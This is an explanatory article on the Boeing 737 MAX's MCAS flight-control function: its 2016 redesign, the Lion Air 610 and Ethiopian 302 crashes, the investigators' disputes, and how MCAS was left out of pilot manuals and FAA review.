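MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX measures it with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, that turn to line up with the airflow. The aircraft also uses these readings to correct its airspeed and altitude displays and to trigger the stick shaker, which rattles the pilot's control column to warn of a stall. A faulty vane can therefore set off several alarms that do not obviously have the same cause.

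### The 2016 redesign

Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It would activate only if both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, as in a tight turn. It could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees.

During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speed. An aircraft can approach a stall slowly without much g-force, so Boeing removed the condition that MCAS activate only at high g-force. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so Boeing let MCAS move it by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before.

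As Boeing delivered it, MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (wing panels extended for takeoff and landing) retracted. *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* says that it activated when the angle of attack from either vane exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. But it used only one vane on any given flight and did not compare that vane's reading with the other's. Under the original design, a faulty vane would not have triggered MCAS in ordinary flight because the g-force would have been too low, but after the redesign a faulty vane alone could trigger it.

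### How MCAS repeated itself

MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, as Satcom Guru's *737 MCAS Failure Is Option* (2018) reported soon after the Lion Air crash. A full activation of 2.5 degrees therefore took just over nine seconds. If the angle of attack then fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. With a faulty vane, the reading stayed high, so MCAS never moved it back.

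Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel, which run the stabilizer's electric motor. But using the switches, the most natural way to correct the problem, also reset MCAS, and it started again if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released them. The FAA (2022) listed the reliance on a single sensor and this reset as the first two safety issues with the aircraft.

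Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On the 737, a switch under the cockpit floor normally stops the stabilizer's motor when a pilot moves the column against it. Barshi and colleagues say that Boeing disabled this switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back therefore stopped the stabilizer if the autopilot was pushing the nose down, but not if MCAS was. Nothing in the cockpit showed the pilot which one was responsible. Barshi and colleagues class this as a mode error. MCAS also lacked the automatic disconnection that the NTSB had found on Boeing's autopilots after Nagoya.

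Pilots could stop MCAS by lowering the flaps or by using a pair of cutout switches between their seats, which disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. After using the switches, they had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel.

The flight recorder on Lion Air flight 610 shows how these speeds compared. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, gives stabilizer positions in units of one degree, where a lower number is further nose-down. The first MCAS activation moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about 10 seconds. The captain then held his thumb switch for five seconds, which brought the stabilizer back to 4.7.

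- MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.3 units in 10 seconds, or 0.23 units per second.
- The captain recovered 0.9 units in 5 seconds, or 0.18 units per second.
- At that rate, he needed 2.3 ÷ 0.18, or about 13 seconds, to undo the whole activation.

Suppose a pilot let each activation finish and always corrected it for only five seconds. Each cycle would last 20 seconds, including the five-second wait, and would cost 2.3 − 0.9 = 1.4 units:

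| Seconds since MCAS first started | What happens | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | MCAS activates | 6.1 to 3.8 |
| 10 to 15 | Pilot corrects | 3.8 to 4.7 |
| 20 to 30 | MCAS activates | 4.7 to 2.4 |
| 30 to 35 | Pilot corrects | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| 40 to 50 | MCAS activates | 3.3 to 1.0 |

The elevator cannot make up for this indefinitely. With the stabilizer at 2.1 units, the captain of the Ethiopian aircraft pulled with 100 to 125 pounds of force and barely kept it level. In the example above, the stabilizer would pass 2.1 units after about 45 seconds. The point at which the elevator can no longer compensate depends on speed, because faster air pushes harder on the tail, and the Ethiopian aircraft was flying unusually fast.

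### Four seconds and ten seconds

To estimate how dangerous a false MCAS activation would be, Boeing had to predict what pilots would do. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee that investigated the MAX, said at its October 2019 hearing that Boeing and the FAA had assumed pilots would react correctly within four seconds (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) gives three seconds, probably because it leaves out a second for noticing the problem. Boeing expected pilots to pull back on the column and then use the thumb switches to remove the force, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS*.

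At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, less than half of a full activation. A pilot who reacted that quickly would therefore face a fairly mild problem.

Boeing extended this reasoning to repeated activations. An international panel of regulators, quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), found that Boeing considered several false activations no worse than one because it assumed the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position after each. Boeing never simulated repeated activations, according to the Los Angeles Times.

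But one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation in a simulator. By then, the redesigned MCAS would have finished moving the stabilizer. DeFazio said Boeing had information that such a slow response could lead to the loss of the aircraft. Business Jet Traveler's *House Report Blasts Boeing, FAA for 737 Max Failures* quotes the committee as calling it "inconceivable and inexcusable" for Boeing to withhold this result from the FAA and its customers, although no rule required the company to share it.

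One pilot's reaction in a simulator doesn't show how often airline pilots would be that slow. But test pilots are used to faults and often know that one is coming, so there was little reason to expect airline pilots to react faster. Boeing should at least have tested the four-second figure on more pilots after this result.

On Lion Air 610, the accident flight, the captain called for the flaps about eight seconds after MCAS started, and one of the pilots first used the thumb switches after about 11 seconds. The captain regained control, but the aircraft had lost about 600 feet and had briefly been descending at 3,570 feet per minute.

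### The flight from Denpasar

The Lion Air aircraft was about two months old. On 26 October 2018, warnings about the captain's speed and altitude displays appeared on a flight from Tianjin, China, to Manado, Indonesia. An engineer at Manado suggested continuing to Denpasar, Bali, for repairs. Maintenance staff there replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October.

The replacement sensor read 21 degrees too high. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, an earlier repair had left it miscalibrated. The staff at Denpasar did not catch the error when they installed the sensor, and the investigators could not establish whether they had tested it properly.

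That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight, and the captain's and first officer's displays showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to move the stabilizer. Aviation Safety Network records three automatic nose-down movements before the crew used the cutout switches. They adjusted the stabilizer with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

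An off-duty pilot qualified on the MAX was also in the cockpit, according to *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (Swaragita, 2019), and the Los Angeles Times reported that he helped disable the system. He did not have to fly the aircraft or talk to controllers, so he may have found it easier to see what was happening.

None of the three knew about MCAS. They treated the symptoms as a runaway stabilizer, a known fault in which the stabilizer moves without a command and for which pilots already had a checklist. The captain decided to continue to Jakarta because he could control the aircraft and the weather was good. The investigators called it "highly unusual" to continue with a stall warning active.

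After landing, the crew reported several faults but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. As a result, neither the maintenance staff at Jakarta nor the next crew had a record that the stabilizer had moved by itself.

Another missing piece of information made the sensor fault harder to find. The MAX was supposed to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when its two vanes gave different readings, but the message did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet, including this aircraft. DeFazio said it worked only if an airline had bought an upgrade, and that Boeing knew this but did not tell airlines until after the crash. KNKT found that only the maintenance steps for that message would have fixed the problem. Because the crew never saw the message, they could not report it, and maintenance staff had no reason to follow those steps.

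### Lion Air 610

The next morning the same aircraft took off for Pangkal Pinang with 189 people on board. The recording of the pilots' briefing before departure contains no discussion of the previous day's faults.

The stick shaker started as the nose lifted off. Soon the captain's display showed 164 knots and the co-pilot's showed 173. The co-pilot asked whether the captain wanted to return to the airport, but he did not answer. The captain then called for the steps pilots are supposed to memorize for unreliable airspeed, but the co-pilot did not respond and later had trouble finding the checklist.

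Barshi and colleagues point out that this confusion began before MCAS activated. The 737 has largely separate instruments for each pilot, and when the two sides disagree, the crew has to work out which is wrong. These pilots also had a stall warning just above the ground, where a real stall would probably have killed them. Barshi and colleagues think fear and stress reduced the pilots' ability to reason, which is plausible, although nobody could measure it.

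About two minutes after takeoff, the crew finished raising the flaps and MCAS activated. The captain ordered the flaps down again, which stopped it. MCAS would have stayed off if the flaps had stayed down, but the crew raised them again, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of why.

For the next several minutes, the captain did roughly what Boeing had assumed a pilot would do. After each activation, he used the thumb switches to return the stabilizer to about the right position. Barshi and colleagues count 21 activations that he countered this way. He never told the co-pilot what he was doing, and with the control column shaking in his hands, he may not have been fully aware of the pattern himself.

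He then asked the co-pilot to take over. The aircraft was flying normally, but MCAS activated again. The co-pilot used the thumb switches too little, the stabilizer moved further and further nose-down, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

So Boeing's assumption held for the captain but not for the other pilot. Even the captain's corrections were not enough, because MCAS could keep activating for as long as the sensor was wrong. The cutout switches would have stopped it, but the checklist for a runaway stabilizer described continuous movement. MCAS moved the stabilizer for only a few seconds at a time, often because the captain had interrupted it, so a pilot who knew nothing about MCAS could easily fail to recognize this as a runaway stabilizer.

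### What pilots learned in November 2018

Over the next two weeks, pilots received this information:

| Date | Document | What it told pilots or airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 29 October | Flight manual and MAX training | Nothing about how MCAS worked |
| 6 November | Boeing bulletin TBC-19 | A false angle-of-attack reading can move the stabilizer nose-down for up to 10 seconds at a time; it can restart five seconds after the pilot releases the thumb switches; use the runaway stabilizer checklist |
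| 7 November | FAA emergency airworthiness directive | Airlines must add similar warnings and instructions to the flight manual within three days |
| 10 November | Boeing message to airlines | The function is called MCAS; it works in manual flight with the flaps up, moves the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees and can repeat |

KNKT reprinted all three notices. The bulletin and the directive did not name MCAS, but they gave pilots the most urgent facts, that the movement could come in bursts and that the cutout switches would stop it. Both also included a note that pilots "can" use the thumb switches to relieve the force on the column before using the cutout switches. A pilot under pressure could easily overlook the note or take "can" to mean that the step was optional.

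Neither document explained that MCAS worked only with the flaps up. A crew whose stick shaker activated just after takeoff could have avoided MCAS by leaving the flaps down, but only Boeing's message of 10 November gave them enough information to work this out. Boeing sent that message to airlines, which then had to pass it on to their pilots.

Many pilots were angry that they had not known about MCAS. DeFazio said pilots had asked him how they could be the backup for a system they had never heard of.

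### Ethiopian 302

Ethiopian Airlines sent its pilots the new information through Logipad, an electronic document system. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, later objected that this system did not let the airline check whether pilots had read and understood the information. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, pilots received instructions but no formal training after the Lion Air crash.

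On 10 March 2019, flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack reading failed shortly after takeoff, and the captain's stick shaker started. The BEA describes what followed in comments it asked Ethiopia to attach to the official report.

The stall warning required the pilots to switch off the autopilot and the autothrottle. Instead, the captain tried several times to engage the autopilot and succeeded at about 1,000 feet. The autopilot responded to a false minimum speed by lowering the nose to accelerate, moved the stabilizer from 5.6 to 4.6 units, and disconnected after 33 seconds. The autothrottle stayed on and kept the engines at takeoff thrust for the rest of the flight.

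MCAS activated four times:

1. As the flaps finished retracting, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain pulled hard on the column but used his thumb switch for only two seconds.
2. MCAS started again. The captain interrupted it and held the switch for nine seconds, which cancelled this activation but not the earlier one. While he was doing this, the crew moved the cutout switches. The stabilizer was at 2.3 units, and he was still pulling with 80 pounds of force.
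3. MCAS sent another command, but the motor was disconnected and the stabilizer did not move.
4. The crew could not raise the nose enough with the hand wheel. Near the end of the flight, electric power evidently returned to the motor, because the stabilizer responded to two very short presses of a thumb switch. About five seconds later MCAS moved it nose-down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

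The crew had therefore used the switches that the bulletin recommended, and MCAS stopped moving the stabilizer. But the stabilizer was still far out of position, and the aircraft was accelerating beyond its 340-knot limit, with the BEA recording speeds of 360 to 375 knots. At that speed, the air pressed so hard on the tail that the pilots could not manage the forces on the column or the hand wheel. The FAA's directive told pilots to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight, but this crew had almost no way left to raise the nose. Switching the motor back on gave them electric control again but also let MCAS use the motor.

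### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Ethiopia's investigators listed MCAS as the only probable cause in their final report. The BEA and the NTSB agreed that MCAS had contributed, but objected that the report largely left out the crew's performance. The NTSB wrote that correct use of the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane".

The BEA criticised the captain for insisting on the autopilot, using too little electric trim and not reducing thrust. It also noted that the co-pilot had only 300 hours of flying experience and seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. In simulator sessions, other crews found it instinctive to hold the thumb switch until the force on the column went away. But these crews presumably knew what they were testing, and they were not in danger.

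The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that Ethiopia blamed production defects, while the NTSB and the BEA thought a bird had probably hit the vane. The BEA based this on wind tunnel tests and an analysis by the sensor's manufacturer, which had a stake in the finding. Birds hit aircraft and parts fail, so Boeing had to expect that a vane would sometimes give a false reading.

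The NTSB was probably right that a crew could have saved the aircraft. They would have had to use the thumb switch for about 12 or 13 seconds to undo the first MCAS activation, then use the cutout switches and reduce thrust. But that is a lot to expect of two pilots with a continuous stall warning and conflicting instruments on a flight that lasted six minutes. The BEA's criticisms are strongest for the period before MCAS started, because the crew did not need to know about MCAS to follow the stall procedure or notice that the engines were still at takeoff thrust.

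### Design, maintenance and the crews

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610 and did not rank them. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports an investigator's view that the accident would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent. The factors included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing information in the manual, the miscalibrated sensor and the incomplete maintenance log. The last factor, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives quotes, concerned weaknesses in the pilots' manual flying, checklist use and communication that their training records had already shown.

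Maintenance explains why the Lion Air sensor was wrong, and nobody grounded the aircraft that night because log entries were missing. Maintenance does not explain the Ethiopian accident, where the sensor apparently worked until just after takeoff. The crews also made different mistakes. The Lion Air captain repeatedly corrected the stabilizer but never used the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew used the switches before they had corrected the stabilizer enough.

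The common factor in the accidents is the design of MCAS. On an older 737, the same false readings would have set off the stick shaker and the disagreement messages, a serious distraction, but there would have been no MCAS to push the nose down. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once in response to a false reading, which supports this explanation. The design does not excuse the maintenance errors or the crews' mistakes, but airliners have to tolerate some of both.

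It is harder to say how much the missing information mattered. The crew from Denpasar knew nothing about MCAS and landed safely, while the Ethiopian crew had apparently received the new instructions and still crashed. Knowing about MCAS was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a malfunction.

Lion Air 610 is the case where knowing about MCAS would most likely have helped. The captain had the aircraft under control for several minutes and had already seen MCAS stop when the flaps came down. If he had known why, he could have left them down. He could also have used the cutout switches or, before handing over control, at least warned the co-pilot to keep using the thumb switch. The crew from Denpasar might have helped too. If they had known about MCAS, they would have had a name for what they had seen and a clearer reason to log it.

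## The 737 MAX: why MCAS was left out of the manual

A draft of the MAX manual included MCAS, but in March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove it, and the FAA agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how this happened. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. They were very critical of both Boeing and the FAA, so their conclusions need checking against other investigations.

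Two reports help explain why MCAS was left out of the manual. The Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, published a timeline of the MAX's certification in June 2020. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) came from a panel that the FAA had set up. A former NTSB chairman led its 28 members, who came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX.

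### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

In 2011 Airbus was selling the A320neo, a version of the A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put new engines on the 737. Airlines that already flew the 737 could move their pilots to the MAX after a short course, while switching to Airbus would have meant training them on a different aircraft. Simulator sessions would have reduced that advantage, because airlines have to pay for the simulator and take pilots off their normal flights.

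When a manufacturer changes an existing aircraft, the FAA decides how much extra training its pilots need. There are five levels:

| Level | Differences from the older aircraft | Training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots should know about them, but they hardly affect how the aircraft operates | Reading, such as a bulletin, with no test |
| B | Minor changes to procedures | Lectures, videos or a computer course, followed by a test |
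| C and D | Larger changes | Practice on training devices, which are more realistic at Level D |
| E | Changes that pilots need to practise in flight or in realistic simulation | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself |

Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B training. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that this was a design objective. In May 2013 he sent senior colleagues a list of 14 unresolved issues, including keeping the training course at Level B and to 16 hours or less. His concerns included a change to the autopilot that MCAS had made necessary.

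Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines, which flies only 737s, reportedly promised a discount on each MAX if its pilots needed simulator training. If the FAA had required that training, Boeing would have lost money on the discount for every MAX it delivered to Southwest. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to make the differences between the MAX and the 737NG look small. It also had a good deal of control over how the FAA saw those differences, because the agency depended heavily on Boeing to describe them.

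### An addition to Speed Trim

The 737 already had a function called Speed Trim, which automatically moves the horizontal stabilizer to help keep the aircraft at a steady speed. MCAS also moved the stabilizer and was technically part of the same system.

On 21 May 2013 Boeing employees wrote in a company database that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" because manuals and training have to change. They proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and calling the function "revised speed trim".

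The group settled on a compromise, which one member described in an email on 7 June. They would keep using the name MCAS inside the company, but "externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim". The member explained that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, there might be a "greater certification and training impact". The group also planned to make sure a presentation to European regulators matched this description.

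The 2013 meeting is fairly good evidence that Boeing employees meant to play MCAS down, at least at that time. A company can reasonably want to avoid needless changes to manuals, but these employees were worried that regulators might care about MCAS, and chose a description that made this less likely. They did not argue that it was too minor for pilots or regulators to care about. No senior managers attended, and MCAS was then much weaker than the version on the aircraft that crashed.

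A design memo from November 2012 showed a warning light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate when needed. In May 2014 an employee summarised a meeting on whether to keep a warning of this kind: "With annunciation, failure is minor. Without annunciation, failure is major." Engineers rate failures by how much harm they could do, and worse ratings require stronger precautions. A light would presumably have lowered the rating because pilots who knew that MCAS was not working could have avoided the manoeuvres that required it.

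The same employee asked what a crew would do with the warning, and whether the existing "speed trim fail" light could also cover MCAS. Boeing chose that option. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, later told Congress that the light had taken over the function.

A separate MCAS light would not have warned either of the crews that crashed, because on both flights MCAS activated when it should not have. But it would have shown the name MCAS to every MAX pilot, and the manual would have had to explain what the light meant.

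### The redesign and the email to the FAA

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, and he dealt with the FAA about manuals and training. (A jury later acquitted him of fraud.) According to the committee, two things happened on 30 March 2016:

1. At about 8 a.m. the senior managers of the MAX programme approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds.
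2. At 11:16 a.m. Forkner emailed an official in the FAA group responsible for pilot training and asked to remove MCAS from the manual and the training material.

Forkner told the official that MCAS operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope" and was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it working. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed.

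Two notes in the committee's report date this email to 3 March, weeks before the approval. The main text and several other notes give 30 March, so the earlier date is probably a mistake.

The timing doesn't show that Forkner misled the FAA, although it looks bad for Boeing. He may not have known about the redesign, in which case he was honestly describing the old version. The committee could not interview him and found no evidence of whether anyone had told him. Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, both thought somebody should have told him but were not certain that anyone had.

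His description was also flawed regardless of the redesign, because it covered only how MCAS behaved when it worked properly. Even the new version would rarely have activated on an ordinary airline flight with good sensors. Pilots needed to know about MCAS mainly because of what it would do with a faulty sensor.

On 17 January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the differences tables as well. These tables list how a new version of an aircraft differs from the old one, and the FAA uses them to decide what training pilots need. He made the request almost ten months after the redesign and less than two months before the FAA certified the aircraft.

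### What Boeing's own engineers understood

Some Boeing engineers had asked about the weaknesses that later mattered most. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the stabilizer, another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

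A third engineer asked whether the test pilot's experience was a safety issue. The reply was that it probably was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position. Something close to this happened on Lion Air 610. At a meeting on 22 June, engineers and pilots discussed a false high reading and concluded that they did not need to redesign MCAS for it, because MCAS's effect would be small compared with those of other systems reacting to the same fault.

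Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Neither he nor Leverkuhn had heard about the test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

Different people at Boeing knew different important facts, and some believed the opposite of what their colleagues knew. This makes deliberate concealment by the whole company less likely, but it does little to excuse Boeing, because the senior engineer responsible for the aircraft's design and certification should have known how many sensors MCAS used.

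### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so American law allows it to delegate some of the work. Boeing had a unit of employees, known as authorized representatives, who could approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid them, but in this role they were meant to act for the FAA.

The FAA and Boeing had divided the MAX certification into 91 plans, and by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of them, or 87 percent. The FAA at first kept control of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it handed over approval of one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. FAA staff had just rejected the second analysis because it needed corrections, and they left Boeing's unit to approve the corrected version.

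The arrangement has a clear advantage, because a company's own engineers know its aircraft better than an outsider can. It only works as oversight if they tell the FAA when something worries them. The committee found several occasions on which this did not happen:

- An authorized representative approved the 2013 plan to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim.
- The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was an authorized representative and did not raise it with the FAA.
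- At least four authorized representatives wrote, reviewed or received documents that mentioned the ten-second test. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

No specific rule required them to pass on these concerns, and they may have found it hard to do so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard reports of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit and recommended that they be able to talk to FAA engineers "without fear of punitive action". According to the Inspector General, the FAA opened a formal case against Boeing over such pressure in November 2018, though the case was unrelated to the Lion Air crash.

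The panel and the committee explain the FAA's part differently. The committee's staff called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. The panel noted that most aviation authorities delegate work, and thought even extensive delegation was safe if the regulator stayed properly involved. It thought the FAA had too few specialists on the MAX and that some of them knew little about important technical parts of the aircraft. Both explanations could be true, but the evidence for a staff shortage is more direct than the evidence for capture.

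### What reached the FAA

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of it and could not independently judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were good enough.

Boeing spread the information about MCAS across long documents on different subjects, and none of those submitted to the FAA assessed MCAS as a complete function. Different groups inside the FAA received different parts. Boeing also did not update all the documents after the redesign, so anyone who relied on the certification plans would have learned about the earlier, weaker version. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment.

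The panel found that once MCAS was removed from the draft manual, the FAA board that evaluated the MAX training was not fully aware of the function and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. The omission therefore eliminated one of the main ways someone might have noticed that it was a mistake.

The Inspector General's account supports the committee's on the most important point. Boeing presented MCAS early on as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not single it out for more detailed review.

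The panel also thought Boeing should have highlighted MCAS as new. Boeing had used a function with the same name on a military refuelling tanker, but that version was much easier to control. It took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls. If FAA engineers had understood the MAX version, the panel believed, they would probably have asked for an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and a manufacturer work through an unusual design question. The FAA produced 88 of these for the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. The panel thought an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

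This judgement is hypothetical, and FAA staff might have missed the danger anyway. But most of the panel's members were regulators who do this kind of work, so their opinion deserves some weight.

Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) focused mainly on Boeing's failure to brief regulators adequately. The panel also criticised the FAA for having out-of-date guidance and very few experts on how people use machines, and for not being involved enough.

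### The alert that did not work

Boeing's handling of the "AOA DISAGREE" alert is a simpler case, because there is no doubt about what the company knew. The alert appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It had been standard on the 737NG since 2006, and Boeing meant it to be standard on the MAX too. Airlines could also buy an indicator, a small dial showing the angle of attack.

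Boeing first told Collins, the supplier that wrote the software, to make the alert depend on the optional indicator, but dropped that requirement in November 2014. Collins then delivered versions in which the alert worked without the indicator. In May 2015 Boeing reported that the alert could appear even when one sensor was supplying no valid data. Collins fixed this in July by making the software first check that the indicator was displayed. This disabled the alert on aircraft without the indicator, which Boeing did not notice when it tested and accepted the fix.

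The missing alert was an ordinary software mistake until Boeing discovered it in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. Boeing's staff decided that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe and put off the correction until 2020, when they planned to update the software for a larger version of the MAX. An authorized representative agreed with the decision.

In October 2017 one employee wrote to a colleague about pilots that "we need a bulletin to let them know what they may be missing". The colleague suggested a less urgent notice to airlines, which Boeing drafted but never sent. In August 2018 Boeing supplied Lion Air with a manual that still described the alert as working. By the time of the crash, the alert did not work on about 200 of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft in service, and neither the airlines nor the FAA knew.

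Boeing maintained that the alert gave pilots extra information and did not call for any particular action. The FAA agreed in February 2019 that its absence was not unsafe. But the FAA also told the committee that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the design the FAA had approved. Mechanics also had a procedure to follow when the alert appeared, although pilots did not.

This comes closer to concealment than anything else in the record of the MAX. Boeing knew that the alert did not work, at least one employee thought pilots should know, and the company kept delivering aircraft with a manual it knew was wrong. But there is no evidence of why nobody sent the notice. Hamilton told Congress that he was not sure, and Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called it a mistake. Boeing had less to gain from silence here than with MCAS, because the notice would have been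 slightly embarrassing but would hardly have led to simulator training. Carelessness about a problem Boeing had already classed as minor seems at least as likely as a decision to hide it.

### Between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated the risk from MCAS using its usual method for aircraft already in service. It reportedly predicted more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the system. The FAA still let the MAX fly, relying on its November directive and the runaway stabilizer checklist until Boeing had new software ready.

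An estimate of this kind covers several decades, so a regulator might reasonably accept the risk for a few months. But the decision depended on pilots recognising the problem and using the checklist in time. Boeing had assumed they would when it designed MCAS, and the Lion Air crash had just given the FAA strong reason to doubt it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not study this period in depth, but it recommended that the FAA review how it analyses risk and decides on interim orders after a fatal accident.

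On 30 January 2019 Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material were still valid. It added that the function did not affect pilots' knowledge, skills or abilities, or the safety of the flight. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed less than six weeks later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after every other aviation authority had done so.

### Boeing's defence

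One of Boeing's two main defenses is that it hid nothing. In September 2020 its lawyer wrote to the committee that employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS many times over several years, using its name and describing it as new. Boeing also said that it had repeatedly told the FAA that the redesign widened MCAS's speed range, and that FAA staff had observed the new version during certification flights.

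Boeing also argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS. Muilenburg told Congress that a manual should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, not teach them the details of every system. Under this argument, if the stabilizer moved when it should not, the crew could use the runaway stabilizer checklist, whatever the cause. Boeing based its assumptions about how pilots would respond on FAA guidance. FAA staff who reviewed the certification after the Lion Air crash found gaps in Boeing's information but no breach of the rules.

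Boeing is right that it did not keep MCAS secret, and the committee accepted this. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation with two slides on MCAS, explaining that it pushed the nose down near a stall. But those slides described the version before the redesign and mentioned only a small movement of the trim wheel, which turns with the stabilizer. Southwest did not pass the information on to its pilots, and Boeing later took MCAS out of the documents it gave to airlines.

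The claim about the FAA is true of only some people there. Staff who flew the redesigned aircraft could have known about the change while the official who approved the training did not. Boeing dealt with both groups, so it was in a better position than either to notice the gap. In its letter, Boeing told the committee that the team at the 2013 meeting had decided to keep the name MCAS, but left out the decision to describe the system externally as an addition to Speed Trim.

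The argument about what pilots needed to know is more serious. A manual that described every function would be too long to use, and pilots in an emergency need a short list of actions more than an explanation. The crew flying from Denpasar stopped MCAS with the existing checklist, with help from a third pilot. The checklist would be enough if a false activation always looked like a runaway stabilizer.

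An MCAS failure was hard for pilots to recognize, for reasons Boeing could have discovered. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off other alarms, and the NTSB found that Boeing had never tested how the combination would affect a crew's choice of procedure. KNKT noted that 737 pilots are also used to Speed Trim moving the stabilizer on its own. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS could therefore mistake its movements for normal ones, though MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

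The FAA guidance is a weak defence for Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not find any studies supporting the reaction times in it. Boeing also had reason to doubt that the guidance fitted this case. After the ten-second test in 2012, one of its engineers asked whether pilots with training or knowledge of the system would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not. In later documents Boeing still based its rating of the danger on "pilot training to recognize the runaway", which may have meant only the ordinary training that every 737 pilot receives. But if a system's safety depends on pilots recognising a fault, leaving the system out of their training makes it harder to rely on them to do so.

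The FAA must approve a short flight manual, but Boeing put most procedures and system descriptions in a longer operating manual, which it could largely change without approval. The panel recommended that the FAA require a documented process for deciding what goes into each manual.

The committee's staff concluded that it was difficult to know whether Boeing had been deliberately deceptive or had shown poor judgement. That conclusion is more cautious than much of their report, and it fits the evidence. The 2013 documents show employees choosing their words to avoid scrutiny and cost, but not that anyone in 2016 or 2017 understood how dangerous MCAS had become and kept it from pilots for that reason. The omission was probably a commercially convenient decision that Boeing employees made when MCAS was weak and did not properly reconsider when it became powerful.

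By October 2019 Boeing had in practice dropped the argument. Hamilton told Congress that the company now understood that pilots wanted more information, and that it would include MCAS in both the operating and training manuals.

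## After the 737 MAX: disclosure law, pilot training and the courts

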